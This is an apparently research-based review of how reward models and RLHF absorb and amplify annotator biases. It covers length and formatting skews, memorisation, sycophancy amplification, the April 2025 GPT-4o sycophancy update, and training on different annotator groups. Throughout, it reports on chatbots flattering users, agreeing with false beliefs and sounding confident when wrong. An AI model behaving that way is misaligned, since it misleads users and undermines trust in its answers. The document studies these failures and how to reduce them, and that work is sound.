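Bharadwaj and colleagues used two measures. In both formulas, N is the number of pairs, m is 1 if the model scores the version with the feature higher and 0 otherwise, and h is 1 if most people prefer that version and 0 otherwise:

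Skew = (1/N) Σ m

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |m − h|

Skew is how often the model chooses the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the majority of people. A model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated if it chooses the feature equally often but in different pairs.

On average, the four reward models tested chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which is less than half but more than twice the human rate of 20.9%. They chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs. For both vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. The models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs that tested structure, but people did so about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6%. The models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than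 people did.

Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across all five features, but some of this reflects disagreement among the human judges. The paper's agreement rates imply that, among pairs with a majority, the three judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Judges choosing by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time. With majorities this unstable, even a reward model that matched human preferences perfectly would often disagree with them.

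### Did training exaggerate the preference for lists?

Bharadwaj and colleagues next examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was a list, the list had won 65.5% of the time. The researchers argue that reward models magnify such subtle skews, and the rise from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% in the models looks like a clear example.

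However, the two figures come from different kinds of pair. Answers in the training data also differ in content, which often decides the winner. The rewritten versions differ in little except the list, so even a small bonus for the list usually decides the winner. People comparing these versions also chose the list about nine times in ten. As calculated above, a 0.64-point bonus that fits the training labels exactly could produce a figure of about 90%, so the list results don't show that training exaggerated the preference for lists.

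The correlations are better evidence that the models depart from human taste. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so people slightly disliked the features on the whole while the models favoured them. But the models may have learned their training labels faithfully, and those labels may have differed from the tastes of the people who judged the rewritten pairs. Answers with jargon, for example, won 54.4% of the training pairs that differed in it, but only 20.9% of the rewritten pairs that people judged.

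### Who labelled the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the choices in the training data as human, but most of them were not. All four reward models learned from a collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, assembled from public datasets. The original version had 81,973 pairs:

| Source | Pairs | Share | Annotator, as listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM, a reward model |
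| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | People |

The last entry is doubtful. According to *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 labelled the generated answers in the training set, and people checked a sample of 500. The Skywork team then turned these labels into preferences by rule, choosing a refusal if the request was harmful and a helpful answer if it wasn't. Nobody compared the two answers, so HelpSteer2, with about 9% of the pairs, is the only source that clearly records human judgments. The four reward models used a later version of the collection with about 5,000 fewer Magpie pairs, which barely changes the shares.

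The study therefore shows that reward models can learn a skew from their training labels, but not that human annotators introduced it. Human preferences may have influenced the labels indirectly through ArmoRM, the model that labelled most of the collection. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM as combining separate ratings for qualities such as honesty, verbosity and safety. But when Zhang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on answers with and without a list, it chose the list 50.5% of the time, so it had no preference for lists as such. It chose bold text 98% of the time. The labels may have favoured lists because they often came with bold text or better content, which would be the second of the two causes described earlier.

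Data labelled by people gives better evidence of their preferences. Besides the WebGPT data, Zhang and colleagues examined about 50,000 comparisons by visitors to Arena, the public site for comparing chatbots. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Visitors also tended to prefer answers with bold text and lists, though generally less strongly than GPT-4 did in other datasets. Averages like these can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the extra content in longer answers.

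### Correcting the models with rewritten pairs

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing answer and left the winning answer unchanged. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

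| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, almost entirely because of jargon and vagueness. These are the only two features for which the improvement is too large to be chance. For structure and sycophancy, the models were already no keener on the feature than people were, so making them less keen could not bring them closer to people. The method also can't teach a model when a list is useful, because the answer with the list always loses in the new pairs. (A later section covers what happens to other biases when developers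 suppress only one.)

The correction barely changed the models' average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this test a coarse measure of usefulness. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has shortcuts of its own. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches datasets for such shortcuts, found that in one part of the test, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected answer. A reward model could do well there partly by marking down long, heavily formatted answers.

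### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used two datasets in which people rated answers in their own conversations with chatbots, so here the preferences really are human. They measured memorisation by training the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of each dataset. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. For each pair, they calculated:

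Memorisation = average P(recorded choice) when the pair is in the training data − average P(recorded choice) when it is not

Memorisation is the difference between the probability a reward model gives the recorded choice after training on the pair and the probability it gives without that training. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, memorisation is 0.6, because the model could not predict the choice from the other data and had to learn it as a special case. If the probability is 0.9 in both cases, the pair follows a rule the model learned from other pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues then trained another model to predict memorisation from features of the answers and the people, to see which features mattered.

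In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 chatbots, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which chatbot had written each answer. The reward models were given only the text, so they must have learned to recognise the chatbots' writing habits, much as BERT recognised some annotators by the questions they wrote. The models gave higher scores to chatbots that people liked on average. When a less popular chatbot had won a comparison, they did badly if the pair wasn't in their training data, and got it right only by memorising it. This shortcut works within PRISM, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular answer is good, and it may fail on a chatbot that the dataset doesn't include.

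In the second dataset, Community, the reward models could not use this shortcut, because all the answers to a prompt came from the same chatbot. They did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics, and conclude that the models had memorised a trace of how the dataset was collected. But education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so the study can't separate their effects. These people may instead have had different preferences, which the models could not predict from other people's choices.

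Preferences for longer answers and for compliance behaved like general rules in both datasets. The reward models easily predicted unseen choices when the preferred answer was the longer one or the one that did what the user asked, but they had to memorise the cases where a short answer or a refusal was preferred. This fits what Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT. Most measures of sycophancy made little difference.

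The models also became most confident about pairs in which people had a strong preference, although memorising would be more useful for pairs in which the preference was weak. In PRISM, the training method took the strength of preference into account, which could produce this result by itself, but the same pattern appeared in Community, where the training method did not. These findings are all associations and do not establish cause. The estimates for single pairs are also noisy, because each rests on only five models that had not seen the pair.

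### Which biases remain in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another* (March 2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested four leading recent reward models and one older model. To test for length bias, they used school maths problems, each with a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer almost three times as long. The older model favoured long answers. Several of the newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data developers had curated to remove the preference for length. The reversal may not extend beyond maths. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, one of these newer models still tended to score longer answers higher (a correlation of 0.27), though longer answers may be better there.

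All five models penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. They also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were stated with doubt, so training a chatbot on these scores would reward it for sounding confident when it is wrong.

Like the models in Verhoeven's study, all five reward models responded to the style of particular chatbots. Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and compared this with its reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. The largest would account for at most 16% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers.

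These biases would be hard to trace to particular annotators. Three of the five models learned from a collection that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes as containing 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated by people and language models together. A bias towards agreeing with the user also remained after this curation. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that these three models could answer correctly unaided, they favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 43% of cases.

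## How preference training enlarges a taste for agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when that belief is wrong. A chatbot can learn it from annotators who only slightly prefer answers that agree with the user. Preference training can then make agreement more common than it was among the answers the annotators chose. The mathematics of this increase is fairly simple, but finding out how much of the sycophancy in real chatbots began with annotators is much harder.

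### Do annotators prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in a public dataset from Anthropic. They sampled 15,000 pairs of answers in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views, then fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from these features. It predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

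Other things being equal, answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to win. Matching those beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

Matching a user's beliefs is sycophantic only if the beliefs are wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. They examined Anthropic's dataset, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Each margin in the table is the share of pairs in which the more agreeable answer won minus the share in which it lost.

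| Dataset | More agreeable answer won | Less agreeable answer won | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding the remaining pairs, in which both answers agreed with the user equally, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say that annotators teach models to flatter. But Arena's visitors strongly preferred agreement on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. The datasets differ in their prompts, annotators and instructions, so the comparison can't show why their results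 differ.

Annotators may also choose a sycophantic answer because it fools them. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and showed crowd workers two answers to each, one that explained the error and one that argued persuasively for the misconception. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Flattery is an unlikely explanation because the prompts did not express the workers' own beliefs.

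The reward model used to train Claude 2 also sometimes scored sycophantic answers above truthful ones. On the hardest misconceptions, this happened 45% of the time. When the truthful answer corrected the user without explaining why, it happened 95% of the time across all the misconceptions, though that figure probably also reflects a preference for fuller answers.

### How training reweights answers

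Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what preference training does with such a preference. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training that uses a reward model.) Developers typically train a chatbot to earn high rewards without moving too far from the base model, which here means the model as it was before preference training. The ideal solution to this problem gives each answer a new probability:

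new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the strength of optimization, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with high rewards become more likely and the others less likely, and this shift grows with β.

Suppose that 62% of the time, annotators choose an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a reward gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. If all agreeing answers have the same reward and all correcting answers share a lower one, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.49β).

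A base model that agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time has odds of agreement of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. At β = 1, training multiplies these odds by 1.63, which gives odds of 0.70, or a 41% chance of agreement. At β = 4, it multiplies them by 7.09, which gives odds of 3.04, or a 75% chance. The table adds two other starting rates.

| Base model agrees | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 4 |
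|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 13% |
| 30% | 41% | 75% |
| 50% | 62% | 88% |

A base model that agrees half the time ends up agreeing 62% of the time at β = 1, exactly as often as the annotators chose agreement. At any higher β, training amplifies the annotators' preference, and the model agrees more often than they did. A base model that rarely agrees with false beliefs changes by fewer percentage points, because it produces few agreeing answers for training to favour.

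Even a weaker preference has a noticeable effect. If annotators chose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, in line with the largest effect of any feature in Anthropic's data, the model that started at 30% would reach 35% at β = 1 and 53% at β = 4.

### When rewards vary

Real answers differ in many ways besides agreement, including length and the other features that reward models overvalue, so rewards vary within each group. Shapira and colleagues proved a result that holds for any pattern of rewards:

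change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

A is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and r is the answer's reward. Cov is the covariance of A and e^(βr) across the base model's answers. Training increases agreement exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a larger average weight e^(βr) than the others.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the result becomes simpler. If p is the share of the base model's answers that agree:

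change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers)

For the model that started at 30%, with β = 1, this gives 1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.49, or about 10 percentage points, compared with the exact answer of 11.

The reward gap comes from the annotators' choices, so the researchers also defined a measure of annotator bias. It is the average of the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), over every possible pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, where P is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the annotators' choices exactly, this average equals the gap in average rewards. In the example it is 0.49.

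The measure and a simple count of wins can lead to different conclusions. Suppose four fifths of the agreeing answers beat any correction 70% of the time, while the other fifth win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 56% of the comparisons, but the average of the log-odds is −0.24, so very weak optimization would make agreement slightly rarer. At β = 1, though, agreement would rise from 30% to 44%, because the good agreeing answers gain a lot of weight and the bad ones have little weight to lose. The researchers also construct the reverse case, in which a few corrections with very high rewards make agreement rise under weak optimization but fall under strong optimization.

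The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and a training algorithm that reaches the ideal solution. If the reward model fits the annotators' choices imperfectly, the link between their bias and the reward gap weakens. Shapira and colleagues proved a limit on how much it can weaken. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.49 guarantees a positive reward gap only if the reward model's predictions for these pairs are off by less than about 4.4 percentage points on average.

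This bias also differs from a political leaning. An annotator who has it prefers answers that favour a tax when the user supports the tax, and answers that oppose it when the user does. Balancing the two sides of the debate in a dataset therefore does not remove the bias.

### Reward gaps in existing models

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or an objection to the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that were accurate. They scored all the answers with three public reward models trained on human preferences.

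The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so the reward models gave corrective answers the higher average reward on most prompts. Fein and colleagues found a similar result for newer reward models.

The figure may be too high or too low, because the two sets of instructions probably also produced differences in tone and length, which the researchers did not control for. In one of the prompt versions listed in the paper, the user suggests the correct answer, and agreeing with that would not be sycophantic.

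Next, the researchers had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of answers, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. Much of this follows from the set-up, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. More usefully, a gap measured on answers written for the test also predicted how sycophancy changed in another model's ordinary answers.

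Results from a commercial system were mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat the user's mistakes or to give wrong answers that the user had suggested. During its own training with that reward model, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users claimed to like. The effect of a reward model therefore depends on the prompts, the training method and the model being trained. When the researchers added a statement to the reward model's prompt that the user wanted the truth, it consistently picked less sycophantic answers, so its normal scores had sometimes favoured sycophantic answers over better ones that were available.

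### The agreement penalty

If a reward gap causes the problem, developers could cancel it before training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is:

λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average weights e^(βr) of the agreeing and correcting answers. The penalty is zero unless agreeing answers have the larger average weight. In the worked example it is 0.49 whatever the value of β, and the trained model still agrees 30% of the time. The researchers prove that, of the trained models that agree no more often than the base model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary preference training. But it is no less sycophantic than the base model. Because a separate penalty for every prompt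 would be impractical, they also suggest a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average.

They did not test the penalty. To apply it, a developer must know which of the users' beliefs are false and have a program that reliably detects agreement, even when an answer only hints at it. The model may also learn to agree in ways the program misses.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with a penalty on sycophancy. Their reward was a weighted sum of scores on 89 criteria drawn from the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. They fitted the initial weights to each model's rankings of answers according to those principles. The principles discourage sycophancy, but the weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded it. The weight on sycophancy was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

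The researchers then increased the penalty on sycophancy and trained each model on the answers that scored highest. They tested each model by asking it to rate the same text twice, once when the user liked the text and once when the user disliked it. A larger penalty substantially narrowed the difference between the two ratings in all three models, even for a type of text that was not in the training data.

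The method doesn't require anyone to know whether the user is right. It removes the user's opinion from the prompt, generates new answers, and penalises the difference between them and the original answer. However, the experiment corrected preferences that came from models, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on human annotators' preferences.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

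OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had introduced, among other changes, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings served as labels, and the annotators were the users who had written the prompts. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings probably added to the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

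OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. None of them tested for sycophancy, and the results of its other automated behaviour tests looked good. A small user trial also went well, but such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up ratings, so a taste for agreement could raise the trial score just as it had raised the reward in training. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

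The episode fits the theory well, but it is only one case. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI says each change may have contributed. The company's explanation is an "early assessment" and includes no experiment comparing the model trained with and without the thumbs ratings.

### Causes that are hard to separate

Some sycophancy exists before preference training starts. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from the original text predictors to the released chatbots. When a prompt contained a claim about the answer, even the original models shifted towards it, and more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But the original models mostly kept their answers when someone objected, while every later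 version gave way more often.

Some of those later versions had been trained to imitate example answers but had not yet been through preference training, so giving way to an objection can't come only from a model's own preference training. Annotators' preferences could still have played a part, because developers often take example answers from other chatbots that have been through preference training. Yao and colleagues list earlier studies that trace sycophancy to different stages. Part of the conflict between these studies comes from measuring sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer, which depends both on how much the user's claim moves it and on how sure it was before.

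Sycophancy can also come from the instructions given to a language model that acts as the annotator. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness, as likely to reward sycophancy, and had a model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for "social harmony" included "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model with each set of instructions, and again with instructions that favoured the opposite value. The models trained towards the 20 values agreed inappropriately more often than their opposites, by 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps and by 3 points after 1,000. The skew grew with optimization in trained models, as the theory predicts, but the experiment involved no human preferences.

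Information about the user can increase sycophancy without any further training. In the same study, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were invented, so the effect in real use may differ.

Even where annotators clearly prefer agreement, their reasons are uncertain. They may like a supportive tone, or they may share the user's mistake and choose the answer they believe. Shapira and colleagues suspect the second reason matters. If so, reward models should be more sycophantic when trained on the judgements of people who rate answers to their own prompts than when trained on the judgements of people who rate answers to someone else's. Researchers could test this by having both groups judge the same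 pairs of answers, but Shapira and colleagues did not do so.

### A hypothesis about working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose another possible cause, which remains untested. Some annotators read distressing material for long hours, with low pay and little support. The researchers suggest that prolonged strain could make them prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. A reward model could learn this preference in the same way as a preference for agreement with false beliefs, though the two are not quite the same.

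Many annotators working under similar conditions would produce a form of label skew. In one of the paper's illustrations, annotators make 20% of the comparisons under strain, and strain raises the chance that they choose the validating answer by 15 percentage points. Across the dataset, this shifts an even choice to 53 to 47, a reward gap of 0.12. At β = 4, that gap would multiply the odds of a validating answer by about 1.6. These inputs are assumptions, and the true effect could be zero.

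The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful text. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a change in people who compare chatbot answers. Their most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows as they see more distressing content, but testing this requires records that only AI companies and their contractors hold.

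They also predict that affected chatbots will be unusually validating when users describe grief or loneliness, but not when users ask neutral questions. Outsiders can check this, though a chatbot might behave that way because a company designed it to. The pilot study they plan on public models would test only whether their measures of validation work. A controlled experiment could compare the choices of people with and without stress, but it would need ethical review because it could harm the participants.

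## Language models trained on different groups of annotators

If annotators' tastes pass into a chatbot, the chatbot should behave differently when different people label its training data. Testing this is expensive because researchers need preferences from people who have described their backgrounds, and they must then train a separate model for each group.

### The people who labelled InstructGPT's data

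InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. OpenAI chose them partly for how closely their judgments matched the researchers' own. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and almost three quarters were under 35.

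The researchers also checked whether their reward models had learned the preferences of particular contractors. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by people outside the training data, compared with 72.4% for people in it. The small drop suggests that the contractors mostly shared their preferences. But they had all passed the same screening, so the test is weak evidence about people OpenAI would not have hired.

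### Ratings from 1,095 people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, deliberately varied the annotators and then measured the trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This gave 27,375 ratings.

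All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. One asked why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid. A model without safety training generated the answers, and was sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers on any given quality.

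The table shows every statistically significant group difference. These are differences in odds, although the paper describes them as percentage differences in the ratings, for example that men found answers "18% less toxic" than women did. The last column converts each one into the percentage of the first group who would agree with a statement such as "this answer is toxic" if 50% of the second group did.

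| Quality | Groups compared | Difference in odds | Agreement, if 50% in second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men and women | −18% | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men and women | −21% | 44% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives and liberals | +27% | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Black and white people | +44% | 59% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives and liberals | +28% | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Black and white people | +58% | 61% |
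| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | −41% | 37% |

These seven differences come from 70 comparisons, of which three or four would reach significance by chance. A strict correction for that many tests requires a p-value below about 0.0007. Two of the three differences that the training experiment focused on don't meet this threshold: those between men and women on toxicity (p = 0.002) and between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness (p = 0.01). The third, between Black and white people on emotional awareness (p = 0.001), is borderline.

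### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues turned the ratings into preference pairs and trained seven open models on them, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the chatbot to reduce this penalty for each pair:

penalty = −log σ(s(preferred answer) − s(rejected answer))

Here s is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the original one. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with s in place of the reward. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

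For each comparison, the researchers trained two versions of every model, one on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from both groups. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers. The differences below are in points out of 100, averaged over the seven models.

| Trained on ratings by | Compared with | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −3.5 (p = 0.002) |
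| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +4.9 (p = 0.010) |
| White people | Black people | Emotional awareness | +4.6 (p = 0.001) |

Each effect was limited to the quality the model was trained on. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness.

Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and the models trained on men's ratings were more toxic. Leniency alone does not explain this, because DPO uses only the order of the two answers in a pair. If men rated every answer slightly less toxic than women did, the order would stay the same, and so would most of the training pairs. The groups must have ranked some answers differently, or the difference arose from which people and answers happened to be in each set.

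The difference between the models could well be due to chance. Only 138 participants were Black, so the models in that comparison learned from at most 690 ratings per group. Participants also rated answers drawn at random, so the two groups' ratings covered partly different answers. Repeating the training doesn't remove this problem, as with the classifiers trained on different screen layouts. A useful control would be to split one group in half at random, train a model on each half and see how far the results differ.

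Agreement within the groups was low. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among both men and women, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white participants and 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on women's preferences therefore learned from women who often disagreed with each other.

The choice of judge matters most for the results on emotional awareness. Black participants gave higher ratings for this quality than white participants did, so they may have understood it differently. If GPT-4o-mini scores it more as white liberals would, models trained on white liberals' ratings will score higher even if each group's model suits that group equally well. Two experts checked 50 of GPT-4o-mini's scores and agreed with about 85% of them, but this can't rule out such a bias. Nobody asked Black or conservative participants to rate the models trained on their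 own groups' preferences. The experiment is decent evidence that the choice of annotators can change a model's scores by a few points, but it doesn't show that any group's feedback makes a model less emotionally aware.

### Rating scales and training methods

In a second experiment, Ali and colleagues compared rating scales. Compared with no training, training on toxicity ratings reduced the models' toxicity by 24.2 points with a five-point scale, 22.5 with a three-point scale and 19.8 with a two-point scale. They conclude that the five-point scale is 22% more effective than the two-point one.

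However, participants saw only the five-point scale. The researchers created the other two scales afterwards by merging categories, and for the two-point scale they also dropped every "neutral" rating. The experiment therefore measures the effect of discarding detail and data, and people given only two options might have answered differently.

The training method made a larger difference. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points. GRPO, which has the model write several answers and rewards those that score above their average, reduced it by only 2. That gap is about four times the one between training on women's and men's ratings.

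### Five ways to handle disagreement

The most striking result concerns how the researchers combined ratings of the same answer. The table's second column shows how many labels each method leaves, calculated from the paper's totals. Ali and colleagues don't report how many training pairs these labels produced.

| Method | Labels left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −24.2 |
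| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −22.9 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −15.8 |
| Keep one person's rating | 1,761 | −14.6 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 240 to 270 | −3.9 |

Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating worked 53% better than taking a majority vote. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that suppressing minority views weakens training. But keeping every rating left about three times as many labels as majority voting, and about 20 times as many as requiring unanimity.

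The fourth row helps separate these explanations. Keeping one person's rating per answer is much like deleting two thirds of the full set of ratings. Each label is still one person's unaltered opinion, but the reduction in toxicity falls from 24.2 points to 14.6. Much of the advantage of keeping every rating could therefore come from having more ratings.

The number of labels can't fully explain the results, because averaging leaves no more labels than voting but did almost as well as keeping every rating. The likely reason is that an average uses all the ratings, while a vote among three raters on a five-point scale often wastes them. If three people answer 1, 2 and 5, there is no most common rating, and the researchers' rule picks one at random. The average is 2.7, which rounds to 3. This would also explain why voting barely beat keeping one person's rating.

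Averaging hides disagreement, as voting does, because an average of 3 could come from three people who all answered 3 or from answers of 1, 3 and 5. The success of averaging is therefore evidence against the idea that models need to be trained on the disagreement itself. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that developers should not discard ratings they have paid for.

The measure of success also favours methods that reduce toxicity the most, whether or not the annotators wanted such a large drop. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on representing diverse preferences, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three possible goals: covering the range of views that people hold, following a stated perspective faithfully, and giving each answer as often as a population would. A low toxicity score doesn't show that a model has met any of these goals.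 Testing whether minority views had survived would require comparing the models' behaviour with the preferences of people who were not in the training data.

### Do annotators have stable preferences?

Training on a group's preferences makes sense only if its members have preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often doubtful. They draw on survey research dating back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four kinds:

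- **Non-attitudes:** the annotator has no opinion but answers anyway. One person rated the same exchange, in which a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.
- **Constructed preferences:** the annotator forms an opinion on the spot, and it depends on what comes to mind. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
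- **Measurement artifacts:** the task has gone wrong. One person gave an answer that merely repeated the prompt 47 and later 1.
- **Genuine preferences:** the annotator has a real view, which should stay much the same over time and under different wordings.

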